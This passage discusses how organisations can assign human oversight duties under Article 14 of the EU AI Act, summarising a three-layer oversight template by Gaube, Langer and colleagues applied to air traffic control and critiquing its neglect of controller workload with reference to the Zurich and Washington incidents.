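Article 14 leaves organisations to work out who should do what. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a template for this and fill it in for air traffic control. They divide oversight into three layers:

| Layer | Who | Duties | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Check the AI's predictions, alerts and advice; supervisors also watch the workload across sectors | Override the advice, switch off a faulty system, move work between sectors |
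| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and AI developers | Look for repeated errors and trace their causes | Change or retrain the software, decide where to use it |
| Compliance | Compliance, safety and audit staff | Check that the organisation and its systems meet the rules | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend a system or a person |

The main advantage of such a template is that responsibility no longer rests only on the person at the screen. If Skyguide had filled one in before the maintenance work in Zurich, it would have had reason to name someone to tell the controller that the visual conflict alert was off, and it might have noticed that nobody had that job. Gaube and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied the template to hiring, where two official overseers could each have left a decision to the other.

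In the air traffic example, controllers oversee the AI as part of their normal work by accepting or rejecting its advice. This keeps them involved, but it also means that the AI's overseers are overloaded whenever the controllers are. Gaube and colleagues list heavy workload and an unclear division of responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as risks. In the Washington tower, the supervisor did not realise how busy the controller was.

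They are too optimistic when they write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control. One controller working at two desks in Zurich could not properly oversee the traffic, let alone the equipment. Elsewhere they warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. Their air traffic example would guard against this better if it included how much time each person has for each duty and who takes over when that time is not enough.
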